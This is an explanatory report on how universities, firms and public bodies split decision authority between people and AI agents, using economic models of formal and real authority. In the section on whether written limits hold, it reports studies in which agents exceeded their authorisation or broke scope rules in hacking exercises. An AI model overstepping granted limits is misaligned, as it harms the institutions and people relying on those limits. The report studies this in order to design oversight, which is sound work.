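# How Institutions Divide Decision Authority Between People and AI Agents

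## What an institution's decision consists of, and what AI agents now do

Universities, companies and public bodies act through people who hold decision authority, a recognised right to settle matters on the institution's behalf. A dean uses it to make an appointment, for example, and an official to grant a permit. In the past few years, many institutions have begun to give parts of the work to AI agents, software that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, without a person approving each step. They usually say that people keep the final decision. Because the final say is only one part of a decision, checking that claim requires identifying the other parts and who or what carries them out.

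### What an AI agent is

The simplest decision software only produces a number. A bank's credit model, for example, takes in an applicant's record and returns a probability of default. An AI agent takes a series of steps toward a goal it has been given. It is usually a large language model (a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text) with access to tools such as a database, a web browser or an email account. It generates a step, uses a tool, takes in the result, and repeats this until it reaches the goal or hits a limit.

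An expert group at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that works on economic policy, has drawn up a similar definition. As *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* summarises it, agents "perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy", use tools as needed and adapt to changing inputs. The group reserves "agentic AI" for larger systems in which several coordinated agents split up a complex task and work on it for long periods with little supervision. This difference matters less for the question of who decides than it does to engineers, so "agent" here covers both.

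In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, which are easy to confuse. For a research grant application, "This project has a 70% chance of finishing on time" is a prediction, and "fund it" is a recommendation. Entering the project on the list of winners is a decision, and sending the letter is execution. A scoring program stops at the prediction and an advisory chatbot at the recommendation, but an agent with the right permissions can do all four.

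In *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements points out that a prediction is one input to a manager's reasoning, whereas a language model's recommendation is a proposed action with its justification attached. When such proposals come routinely and fit a busy manager's schedule, Park argues, decision support starts to work as delegated judgement. So the line between advising and deciding is already blurred, even for systems that can only make recommendations.

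Burley (2025), in *AI Agents in Higher Education*, distinguishes moral autonomy from functional autonomy. Moral autonomy is governing oneself by one's own reasons, with the responsibility that brings. Functional autonomy is the capacity to operate without moment-to-moment human intervention. Only functional autonomy is at issue when an office gives an agent more to do, and an agent can have a great deal of it without being something anyone could hold responsible.

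### The four steps

The most useful way of dividing up a decision is more than forty years old and had nothing to do with computers. The economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen wanted to know why organisations survive when the people running them do not bear the financial consequences of what they decide. Managers of a large company spend the shareholders' money, and a university president spends the donors'. The answer that Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, gave is that such organisations split each important decision into steps and keep the steps in different hands. They named four:

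1. Initiation: generating proposals.
2. Ratification: choosing which proposals go ahead.
3. Implementation: carrying out the chosen ones.
4. Monitoring: measuring how well the people responsible performed, and rewarding them accordingly.

Fama and Jensen group initiation and implementation as "decision management", because the same people usually do both. They call ratification and monitoring "decision control". Their rule is that nobody should have exclusive rights to both the management and the control of the same decision. Bookkeepers follow a version of this rule when they don't let the person who sends out the bills also record the payments.

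Suppose a university research office has money for 20 small grants and receives 240 applications. To initiate the decision, the office has an AI agent check every application against the eligibility rules, score the eligible ones on the published criteria and draft a ranking, with a paragraph of reasons for each place. A committee of professors then ratifies the decision by reviewing the ranking, moving a few names and approving a list of 20. The agent implements the decision by writing and sending 240 letters and opening accounts for the winners. Some months later, the office monitors the process. It checks whether the right people got the right letters and whether the eligibility check wrongly excluded any applications, and it decides whether to use the agent again next year and with what instructions.

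The agent has decision management and the people have decision control. This seems to be the usual arrangement. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) reports on interviews with practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries, including AI developers, companies that use agents, public bodies and academic institutions. No organisation reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. Many let agents work alone up to a fixed checkpoint, where a person has to review or approve the work before anything further happens. The interviews describe practice at one point in time, and they are better evidence of where the checkpoints are than of how carefully people review the work there.

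There are exceptions, mostly experiments. Andon Labs, a startup, put one agent in charge of a small café in Stockholm and another in charge of a shop in San Francisco. According to Duet (2026), in *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, the two agents set prices, dealt with suppliers, and interviewed and chose job candidates, so the agents handled every part of these decisions, including ratification. Day-to-day operations kept running, but the café's agent ordered large quantities of supplies that did not match the menu it had designed. A second reviewer would probably have caught this kind of mistake.

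The central reason for delegating in Fama and Jensen's theory about managers and shareholders also applies very well to software. They argued that organisations should let those with "specific knowledge", detailed information that is costly to pass on, initiate and implement decisions. In the research office, the agent is useful because it has processed all 240 applications in full and the committee has not. This also means that the committee ratifies proposals whose details it has mostly not seen. University trustees have long been in a similar position. Fama and Jensen observed that they are mainly donors with no expertise in the details of research or teaching, and that they rely on faculty senates, appointments committees and outside peer reviewers. Ratifiers can know less than the proposer if they have an independent source of information.

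Other parts of the theory apply poorly to AI agents. Fama and Jensen gave a large role to colleagues, who see one another's work up close and notice things that superiors miss, and to people's concern for their own careers. Agents have no careers, and Duet adds that they lack employees' legal accountability and reputational incentives, so an organisation has to supply the missing restraint from outside. Splitting the steps still makes sense, but ratification and monitoring have to provide more of the restraint that once came partly from ambition and colleagues' scrutiny. Fama and Jensen also analysed only private organisations, so applying their steps to a ministry extends the theory, though in a natural way.

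The steps are also harder to separate in practice than on paper, and what looks like preparation can include a whole decision. If the agent's eligibility screen removes 60 of the 240 applications and the committee receives a ranking of the other 180, the agent has proposed the 60 refusals, settled them and posted the letters, although nobody changed the rule that the committee decides.

Formal authority is the right to decide under an institution's rules. In the research office, the committee has it. Real authority is effective control over the outcome, regardless of who holds that right. Park, following the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, attributes it to whoever controls information and initiative.

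### In, on and over the loop

Institutions often describe their arrangements by where people stand in relation to "the loop", the agent's cycle of acting and taking in results. They rarely use Fama and Jensen's terms.

A person is *in the loop* when the agent must wait for approval before acting. For example, no letter leaves the research office until the committee has approved the list. A person is *on the loop* when the agent acts without waiting for approval while someone watches and can step in. The letters would go out in batches through the day, and an officer watching the log could stop them. People are *over the loop* when they set the goals and limits beforehand and review results in bulk afterwards, without following individual cases. The committee would approve the scoring rule in spring and read a report on the whole round in autumn. Usage varies, and some writers use "over the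 loop" to mean live supervision.

The arrangements differ mainly in how decisions are ratified. With a person in the loop, someone approves each case or each list. With a person on the loop, silence counts as approval. With people over the loop, the institution ratifies a rule and the agent applies it, so no person approves or rejects a particular applicant. An institution can truthfully call any of these human oversight, which is a good reason to ask which one it means.

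Institutions rely more on agents when time is short. Reading 240 applications at 20 minutes each takes 80 hours. If the committee allows itself four hours, it has one minute per application, so it reads the agent's summaries instead. Management theorists use the term "span of control" for the limit on how many subordinates one manager can direct, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies the idea to the number of agents that one expert can supervise before getting too tired or making too many mistakes. That number must depend on the task, since sensitive work may need more accurate oversight, which costs more.

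### How much agents do

Agents are hard to count because statistical surveys tend to measure whether a firm or worker uses AI of any kind. By that measure, use was widespread by late 2026. *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), from Germany's federal statistical office, Destatis, reports that 37% of firms with at least ten employees used AI, up from 26% a year before. Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) reports that in a European Central Bank survey published on 27 November, 44% of employed respondents in the euro area used AI at work at least weekly and about 18% used it daily.

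In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) charts the US Census Bureau's business survey up to its release of 22 October. The chart shows 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees using AI. The figure for the same group in September 2025 was about 13%, but the two are not comparable because the Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function.

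In all of these figures, a clerk who has a chatbot tidy up an email counts the same as an office whose agent sends 240 letters. *The emerging agentic enterprise* (2025), the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of a report by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG, covers agents in particular. It reports that 35% of companies already used agentic AI and another 44% planned to. These figures are a year old, and BCG advises companies on adopting AI, so they deserve less trust than the official counts, even though they measure the use of agents directly. Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama's interviews suggest that agents are moving beyond pilot projects in software development, cybersecurity, public administration and other fields, mostly for structured tasks where someone can check the result and where errors are limited or reversible. None of these sources gives the share of an institution's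 decisions that agents initiate or carry out, but they suggest that agents already do some of this work.

### When would an institution stop making its own decisions?

If agents keep proposing and carrying out more, and people keep approving faster, one might eventually doubt whether the institution is deciding at all. This report calls that endpoint institutional detachment, where nobody acting for the institution sets a decision's purpose, can judge its reasons, can change it, or answers for it. Each part of this definition can be used as a test.

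- **Purpose.** Does anyone acting for the institution set what the decision is for? Somebody at the university has to have chosen whether the fund exists to help young researchers or to win larger grants later. If the aim is simply whatever the agent's scoring happens to favour, the test fails.
- **Reasons.** Can anyone acting for the institution judge why the outcome came out as it did? Receiving an explanation is not enough. Someone must be able to tell a good reason for ranking an application 21st from a bad one.
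- **Change.** Can anyone acting for the institution alter the outcome? This takes the power to do so and also the time and information to use it, whether before the letters go out or on appeal.
- **Answerability.** Does anyone acting for the institution answer for the result, to applicants, trustees or a court, by giving an account of it and accepting the consequences?

A decision is fully detached only if it fails all four, and it can fail some while passing others. The head of the research office may apologise for a wrongful rejection and reopen the case, even though nobody there could have judged the reasons for the rejection. Park describes such a separation in companies that buy their AI from a vendor, where managers remain responsible for decisions while the vendor's training limits what the model can recommend.

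The tests on reasons and change also measure only what people *can* do. A committee that could have overturned the ranking but approved it without reading it passes both. It is hard to say whether that should count as the institution's own decision. Trustees approved budgets they had not read long before AI agents existed, so the research office with an agent should be compared with the office as it ran before, when its staff were overworked.

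## Deciding in advance what an agent may decide

An institution can decide much of the division of authority before an agent starts work. Companies have long done this for employees. For example, a junior buyer may sign orders up to a certain sum, and anything larger goes to a manager. For an agent, the institution has to decide how independently it works, which decisions it works on and where it has to stop.

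### Levels of autonomy

The best-known early scale for dividing work between people and machines comes from underwater engineering. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed ways of controlling undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms remotely, and set out ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the human does everything. At the next, the computer offers a full set of options, and at the highest, it decides and acts without consulting anyone.

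A single automation rating for a whole job doesn't show which part of the job the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore distinguish four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level, so a system can be highly automated in analysing information but barely automated in choosing an action. The paper also warns that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

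*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a five-level scale that names each level after the user's remaining role. The paper's example is a user who asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy.

1. Operator: the user plans and does the research, and the agent helps on request, for instance by suggesting search terms.
2. Collaborator: both plan and work, and the user can edit the agent's plan or take over any of its tasks.
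3. Consultant: the agent plans and does the work but asks for the user's expertise and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, say at a login screen, or when an action needs a signature.
5. Observer: the agent does everything, and the user has only a log to read and an emergency off-switch.

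Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. If they are right, capability alone is not a reason to move an agent to a higher level of autonomy. They suggest that an outside body could test agents and certify the highest level at which each may run, with a new certificate whenever the model, tools or setting change. They also point out that an agent that needs only a user's simple approval to proceed may be about as risky as one that never asks.

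*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these five levels to help organisations sort their own agents by risk. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) object that such schemes offer only a few coarse classes and depend on subjective judgement. They built a continuous score and tried it in a simulated beer supply chain. More autonomy was only weakly linked to costs. Companies near the start of the chain gained from it, while those near the customer lost.

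Trumpler and colleagues also distinguish which decisions an agent may make (its authority) from how independently it makes them (its autonomy). An agent at the approver level might be booking rooms or hiring staff, so an institution has to classify its decisions as well as its agents.

### Sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk

In *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, Sebastian, Weill and colleagues (2026) propose an AI Decision Matrix for settling in advance what an agent may decide. The paper, from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine global companies. The matrix has two dimensions, ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity depends on how clearly the data determine the answer. Risk is how serious the consequences of a wrong answer are, and high-risk errors are often also harder to reverse.

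They divide each decision into framing (defining the problem, the constraints and what counts as success), acting, and learning from the results. "Acting" covers everything from gathering information to authorising and carrying out a choice. Because it combines initiation, ratification and implementation, a company that gives "acting" to an agent still has to specify who approves what.

Their main example is One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that had more than fifty agents in operation in early 2026.

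Routine decisions have low ambiguity and low risk, and the advice is to automate them. People set the limits beforehand, the agent decides within them, and a process owner watches for patterns. The telecom company One New Zealand uses an agent to turn marketers' requests into database queries that pick out groups of customers. The agent cut the time this takes by 60%, and marketing staff still review the groups before a campaign starts.

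Consequential decisions have clear rules but high risk, so people set guardrails, handle exceptions and name a risk owner who can change the system. The phone company One New Zealand puts decisions about whether an agent may act for a customer, for example by upgrading a phone plan, in this category. Its leaders set one absolute constraint, that the company must never get a customer's price wrong, and use it to work out which interactions need a person. They try new agents on small groups of customers first. Agents now resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in the company's app.

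Exploratory decisions, such as coming up with ideas for a marketing campaign, have high ambiguity and low risk. Agents produce options, and staff choose among them and correct mistakes before they matter.

Strategic decisions are high on both. One New Zealand gives the example of balancing demand and capacity in its network. Fifteen agents analyse network data and another recommends how to manage power use, but people make the decision because it trades reliability against cost and customer experience.

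Every agent at the company also has a named business owner who answers for its results. The chief financial officer was the owner of an agent that reconciles accounts.

The interviews covered only executives, and One New Zealand approved the material about itself. The interviews are good evidence of how companies describe their arrangements, but they don't show whether companies using the matrix make fewer mistakes. The matrix also lets agents handle some high-risk decisions as long as the rules are clear, which is debatable. One New Zealand's reason is that having a person answer every question would slow the service without necessarily improving it. That seems fair for phone plans, where the company can refund a customer, but much less so where a company can't undo the damage.

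### Decisions that people keep

Decisions can also move between cells. One New Zealand's marketing teams are developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish, which Sebastian and colleagues describe as a shift from exploratory to strategic. The company is also automating more of its network management. Calling a decision "strategic" is not enough to keep it with people.

An institution can make a decision a reserved decision, which its rules keep for people however capable its agents become. An approval step usually exists because the agent might be wrong, so the case for it weakens as the agent improves. A reserved decision has a different justification, for example that the people who must live with a choice should make it. The law requires some reservations, and AI laboratories have made others for their own work.

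Public opinion is some guide to what belongs on the list. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports an April to July 2026 survey of 289 US adults with experience of AI. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, and each person rated one randomly chosen scenario from each area, which gave 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

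Only 15.0% of the answers were "the entire amount" and 16.0% were "none", so people mostly wanted to hand over part of a task. Average delegation was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), lower for workplace tasks (1.96), and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). On a five-point scale, people trusted an agent alone less (3.02) than a human worker (3.41) or a team of both (3.43). Trust was the strongest predictor of delegation, and each extra point of trust in the agent was associated with about 0.47 points more delegation. Worry that life would become less fulfilling was associated with less delegation, but worry about privacy made no measurable difference after accounting for the other factors.

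Wheeler and colleagues conclude from the written answers that people often favour "bounded autonomy", where the agent does much of the work and a person keeps some involvement, oversight or the final say. Their counts only partly support this. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66.2% included a request for help or collaboration and 48.0% a request for the agent to do the task itself, but only 8.8% included an explicit request to review, approve or override anything. People may have taken the final say for granted, or they may care about it less than the conclusion suggests.

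Most of the sample also liked AI already, and participants rated imagined agents. More importantly, the scenarios were about people's own tasks, and someone who would let an agent book her flight has not thereby agreed to let a university's agent reject her application.

### What a written grant contains

A written grant of authority records what one agent may do in one job. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes a standard form for these grants, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. The form sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. For every action with serious consequences, it also lists why the action matters, whether anyone can reverse it, who must approve it and who takes over if something goes wrong.

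The rest of the form covers spending caps, logs, the systems and data the agent may use, and the people who answer for the agent and accept its risks. An agent that does two jobs needs two grants. An agent that directs other agents can't pass on permissions it doesn't have.

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, add an earlier step, in which a team must justify using an agent at all. Among other things, the team must commit in advance to a measurable gain. In one of their two invented examples, an agent that coordinates hospital discharges would have to cut delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. In the other, they reject using an agent to review computer code because the task is predictable enough for a simpler system.

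The hospital agent may read charts and compare medication lists by itself. It may draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, but it may never sign a discharge order. Arora and colleagues also insist on stop conditions, since somebody should decide deliberately whether an agent keeps trying. For example, the hospital agent gives up control if chart data are still missing after two hours.

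A grant of authority should also expire. The World Economic Forum calls for scheduled reviews, and for fresh approval whenever the agent's tools, scope or setting change. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) gives another reason for expiry. Some agent systems reuse a user's earlier approvals to let similar actions through without asking. The study let approvals build up over a series of harmless computing tasks, then measured the share of later actions that would have needed approval at the start but no longer did. That share rose quickly when a system reused approvals broadly.

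### Five decisions in one department

Suppose a university department wants to use agents for some of its administration. It might sort five of its decisions like this:

| Decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Cell | Who does what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a travel claim | Low | Low | Routine | Agent pays, finance officer checks patterns |
| Grant a one-week coursework extension | Low | Low | Routine | Agent applies the published rule |
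| Confirm that a student has met the degree requirements | Low | High | Consequential | Agent checks the records, staff handle every exception |
| Pick themes for a public lecture series | High | Low | Exploratory | Agent suggests, staff choose |
| Choose the field of a new professorship | High | High | Strategic | Staff decide, agent gathers figures |

The department might also reserve the choice of professorship for people, because that choice largely determines what the department is for. This would remain true even if an agent became excellent at forecasting student numbers.

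If the department spends $60,000 a year on travel, or $5,000 a month, its grant for the travel agent could read as follows:

- Purpose: to repay staff for work trips that the head of department approved in advance. The department manager answers for the results, and the finance officer accepts the risk and can suspend the agent.
- Permitted: paying claims of up to $300 with matching receipts. Several claims for one trip count as one claim.
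- Conditional: the finance officer must approve claims between $300 and $1,000, claims with a missing receipt, and every refusal.
- Prohibited: paying more than $1,000, changing anyone's bank details, or changing the travel rules.
- Total limit: $5,000 a month, counting payments by every agent that draws on the travel budget.
- Stopping: after two failed attempts to read a receipt, the agent passes the claim to the finance officer.
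- Log: the receipts, the rule applied, the payment and the name of anyone who approved it.
- Expiry: 31 July, or earlier if the model, its tools or the travel rules change.

### Who classifies a decision as low risk

Classifying a decision as "low risk" removes most of the checks on it, so it matters who classifies it. In the World Economic Forum's scheme, the unit that wants to use the agent assesses the risk, and a separate risk owner must approve the assessment. This applies Fama and Jensen's separation of management from control to the risk assessment, before the agent makes any decisions. It works only if the risk owner is free to reject the assessment of a unit that would like fewer checks.

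A risk rating also depends on whose losses are considered. Sebastian and colleagues define high risk by financial, operational or reputational impact, which in practice probably means impact on the company. By that standard, wrongly refusing a coursework extension is low risk because it barely affects the department, even though the student may fail the course and lose a scholarship. The World Economic Forum's list of impacts is wider and includes safety, privacy and fairness. If the department considered how a mistake would affect the student, it could let the agent grant extensions by itself but send every refusal to a member of staff.

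### Small decisions that add up

A limit on each action does not limit the total. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that may spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 per day. Three purchases of $90 are each within the first limit, but together they come to $270 and break the second, which nobody will notice unless something keeps a running total. Without its monthly limit, the department's travel agent could pay 40 claims of $290 in a month, or $11,600, and each payment would be within its powers.

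Asking a person to approve each action doesn't solve the problem if the approval screen shows only the latest one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a screen that describes the combined effect of the new action and the earlier ones, and compares it with the user's original instructions.

When there are many agents, the total has to include all of their actions. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) describes a system that counts every agent's irreversible actions toward one shared limit and blocks any action that would exceed it. Agents whose actions were only checked individually exceeded the limit by a factor of 2.4, while those under the shared system stayed within it. Agents can also make the same mistake at once, for instance when a single price alert prompts all of them to buy.

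Spending is easy to add up, but no account records the combined effect of some other decisions. If an agent handles 300 extension requests, accepting doctors' notes and rejecting funeral notices, it has in effect given the department a bereavement policy that nobody chose. Someone has to review the pattern of decisions every term and decide whether the department wants that policy.

### Whether written limits hold

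Neither the World Economic Forum nor Arora and colleagues present results showing that institutions with written grants do better than those without. Arora and colleagues developed their proposal with two senior practitioners and say the next step is a trial on real systems.

There is more evidence on whether agents keep to the limits they are given. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) ran 286 tasks with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software setups, for 6,864 runs in total. In a repeated subset, agents completed the task safely about 75% of the time. Agents could also fail by missing the five-minute deadline, so not all of the other quarter overstepped their limits. Still, a 75% rate is poor for an office that processes hundreds of claims. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, and stronger ones have appeared since.

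Stronger models may not solve the problem, however. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested agents on authorised hacking exercises in which the only way to reach the goal was to break the rules about which systems they could touch. Models with very similar capability differed significantly in how well they followed those rules. Ordinary work should produce fewer violations, because the exercises put agents under the greatest possible pressure to break the rules. Checking only whether the agent succeeded would have missed 331 violations in runs where the agent never submitted a solution.

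This is a good reason to build limits into the systems around the agent, as the World Economic Forum recommends, instead of only writing them into its instructions. If the university's payment system rejects any unapproved claim above $300, that limit holds whatever the agent tries to do. The "work trips" condition is harder to enforce because a payment system can't distinguish a conference trip from a holiday that includes a conference. For that, the department has to rely on the agent's reading of the rule or on a finance officer who checks the receipts.

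## Why the person with the final say may not control the outcome

A finance officer who must approve every travel claim above $300 holds formal authority over those claims. If the officer has no time to look at the receipts and signs whatever an AI agent proposes, real authority has passed to the agent. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built a mathematical model of how this happens between a superior and a subordinate. They had managers in mind, but their model can show how often the person with the final say decides anything, and how much the final say is worth.

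### How often the subordinate decides

In the model, a superior and a subordinate have to choose one project, or none, from several that look the same at first. Some are so bad that anyone who knew nothing about them would rather do nothing than pick at random. Both sides can investigate, and an investigation reveals either everything or nothing. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- E is the probability that the superior becomes informed.
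- e is the probability that the subordinate becomes informed.
- B is the superior's benefit from the project that suits them best.
- α (alpha) is the probability that the subordinate's preferred project is also the superior's. In the general version of the model, it is the fraction of B that the superior gets, on average, from the subordinate's choice.

The university research office fits this set-up if it has one grant for each of 20 subjects and 12 applications per subject. The committee is the superior and the AI agent is the subordinate.

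With probability E, the committee is informed and picks its own favourite, whatever the agent proposes. With probability (1 − E)e, only the agent is informed, and the committee rubber-stamps the agent's choice, meaning it approves the choice without forming its own judgment. Rubber-stamping is sensible in the model because the agent's choice will probably suit the committee and a blind choice could be a disaster. If neither is informed, nobody gets the grant.

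Suppose the committee has time to learn about only a fifth of the subjects (E = 0.2). The agent is informed about nine in ten (e = 0.9), and its choice suits the committee nine times out of ten (α = 0.9). The agent then decides (1 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 72% of the awards. The committee decides 20%, and the other 8% lapse. So the committee chooses four of the 20 grants and the agent about fourteen, although the committee signs every award.

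### What the final say is worth

Aghion and Tirole compare this arrangement with full delegation, where an informed agent's choice always stands and the committee's choice counts only when the agent has none. Leaving out the cost of investigating, the committee can expect:

- EB + (1 − E)eαB if it keeps the final say;
- eαB + (1 − e)EB if the agent has the final say.

If neither side changes how hard it investigates, the final say is worth E·e·(1 − α)·B, because it matters only when both sides are informed and disagree. With the numbers above, that is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × B, or 0.018B. If the office awards 20 grants a year, the committee's right to overrule the agent changes about one award every three years.

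| E | Committee decides | Agent decides | Benefit if committee has final say | Benefit if agent has final say | Value of final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% | 0.810B | 0.810B | 0 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 72% | 0.848B | 0.830B | 0.018B |
| 0.6 | 60% | 36% | 0.924B | 0.870B | 0.054B |

If the committee informs itself on 60% of the subjects, its final say has three times as much influence, and the agent's share of the decisions halves. If the committee stops informing itself altogether, its final say has no influence, because it can still refuse any award but has no basis for doing so. An institution can move from the bottom row to the top row without changing any rules, for instance by taking in more applications without lengthening the meeting.

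The committee also gains more from reading than from having the final say. Raising E from 0.2 to 0.6 gains it 0.076B, about four times what it would lose by giving up the final say at E = 0.2.

These values are small partly because an unsuitable choice does no harm beyond the missed benefit. Suppose instead that one in a hundred of the agent's choices is a fraud that costs the university 20B. The agent's choice is then worth 0.7B on average instead of 0.9B, and the value of the final say at E = 0.2 triples to 0.054B. But a committee that is informed a fifth of the time would still miss four out of five frauds.

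### Why reviewers read less as agents improve

People adjust how much they read to how much they gain from it. A committee that doesn't investigate still gets αeB on average from the agent's proposals, so it can gain at most (1 − αe)B by informing itself. With α and e both at 0.9, that is 0.19B. If the agent improves until both are 0.99, the gain falls to about 0.02B. If its time is worth 0.1B per subject, even a diligent committee would have good reason to study the applications before the improvement and stop afterward.

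Subordinates also gain control when their superior has many people to supervise, because each gets less attention. Aghion and Tirole find that a firm does best when its managers are somewhat overloaded, because subordinates take more initiative when they know their boss can't check everything. They note that a boss with spare time who merely promised not to check would not be believed. Urgency also gives subordinates more control. The sooner a decision loses its value, the less the superior investigates, and if α is high enough, the superior approves without checking at all.

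Having a person on the loop resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. Reversing a decision already under way has its own downside, so the superior steps in only when leaving it alone would be worse. As a result, small departures from the institution's goals go through even when someone notices them.

AI can also leave people higher up less informed. In Ferreira and Li's model (*Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, 2026), chief executives who can consult an AI privately need their directors' advice less, so they share less information with the board. Firms respond by making boards less independent, to encourage chief executives to share more. In such a firm, the AI weakens the board's real authority without making any proposals to it.

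### Choosing between a human and an AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) assigns the roles differently. An institution must give the final say to either an employee or an AI system. E is now the probability that the AI finds the institution's best option, which it does at no extra cost. The employee must work to become informed, succeeds with probability e, and prefers options that bring a private benefit, b. If the one with the final say finds nothing, the other acts as a backup.

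The employee's effort depends on who has the final say. If it didn't, the institution should always choose the AI, and its gain would again be E·e·(1 − α)·B. When the AI has the final say, the employee's findings count only if the AI has failed, so becoming informed is worth (1 − E)b to the employee. When the employee has the final say, becoming informed is worth (1 − βE)b, where β is the fraction of b that the employee gets when the AI's choice goes ahead. This is more than (1 − E)b whenever β is below 1. Athey and colleagues describe an employee working under the AI's authority as tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel".

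The institution should leave the final say with the employee if this raises effort by more than a factor of (1 − E)/(1 − E/α), which is 1.2 when E = 0.6 and α = 0.9. Suppose also that b = 1 and β = 0.75, and that effort costs the employee e²/2, so that e equals the value of becoming informed. The employee is then informed 40% of the time under the AI's authority and 55% of the time with the final say, an increase by a factor of 1.375. The institution gets 0.744B if the AI decides and 0.765B if the employee does. It gains even though the employee is still informed less often than the AI and has interests of their own, because the extra effort makes the employee more likely to be informed when the AI finds nothing.

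By the same reasoning, a more reliable AI can leave the institution worse off. In this example the institution would do best with no AI, because an employee with nothing to fall back on would always become informed, and the institution would get 0.9B. If the AI has the final say, the institution's payoff falls as E rises from zero to about 0.44, and it exceeds the payoff from having no AI only once E passes about 0.89. Athey and colleagues conclude that an institution may prefer an AI less reliable than the best it could get. It may even prefer an "antagonistic" one, biased towards options the employee dislikes, so that the employee works harder to keep it from deciding.

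The direction of these results is easier to trust than their size. The example makes the strong assumption that, when the AI has authority, the employee's effort falls one for one as the AI becomes more reliable. Athey and colleagues prove that a better AI always benefits the institution if effort responds weakly enough, or if the employee's interests differ enough from the institution's. Their model also leaves out the benefit of saving staff time, which is often why an institution wants the AI.

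There is some evidence that AI predictions affect how much effort people make. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, so making less effort did not simply mean deferring more to the AI. There is less evidence on who should hold authority. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on human-centred workplaces and found only 14 that directly addressed that question.

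### Paying people to keep checking

An institution could try to restore reviewers' effort by paying them for accuracy. Suppose checking a file properly takes $2 worth of effort, and the institution pays a bonus for every file that turns out to be correct. If the AI is wrong in one file out of ten, checking raises the chance of the bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $20. If the AI is wrong in one out of a hundred, the bonus has to be at least $200. The business scholars Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this rise in the required bonus as the AI improves the human-AI contracting paradox. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises it for managers.

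Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any scheme based only on accuracy, pay rises without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. More elaborate bonus rules may slow this rise but do not stop it. Random spot checks also fail, because the AI is just as rarely wrong in the files that someone checks.

Their remedy is to plant errors. If the institution puts a deliberate mistake in 5% of files and pays $40 for each one the reviewer corrects, checking is worth $2 per file however good the AI becomes. The planted mistakes have to look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot them and ignore everything else. Professors on a grants committee don't work for bonuses per file, but the share of planted errors they catch could still give the institution a rough measure of E, which it otherwise has to guess.

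Pay may also affect who agrees to review. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models journal peer review. In the model, once AI becomes good enough, people who would have declined an invitation to review accept it and let the AI do the work. The editor gets more reviewers, but they put in less effort on average.

### Where AI agents differ from subordinates

Aghion and Tirole's subordinates care about perks, skills, careers and avoiding work. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that AI agents need not share people's dislike of work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* adds that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda. An agent will probably process all 240 applications just as thoroughly whether or not the committee means to overrule it. Aghion and Tirole's main argument for handing over formal authority is that subordinates take more initiative when nobody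 can overrule them. Most of that argument therefore doesn't apply to such an agent, and the main remaining reason to hand over authority is to save reviewers' time.

If motivation doesn't matter, the order of decisions can depend on errors alone. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2025 model by Zhong in which the last word should go to whoever corrects the most errors for each one they introduce. In December 2025, they thought this was likely to be a person, but not inevitably.

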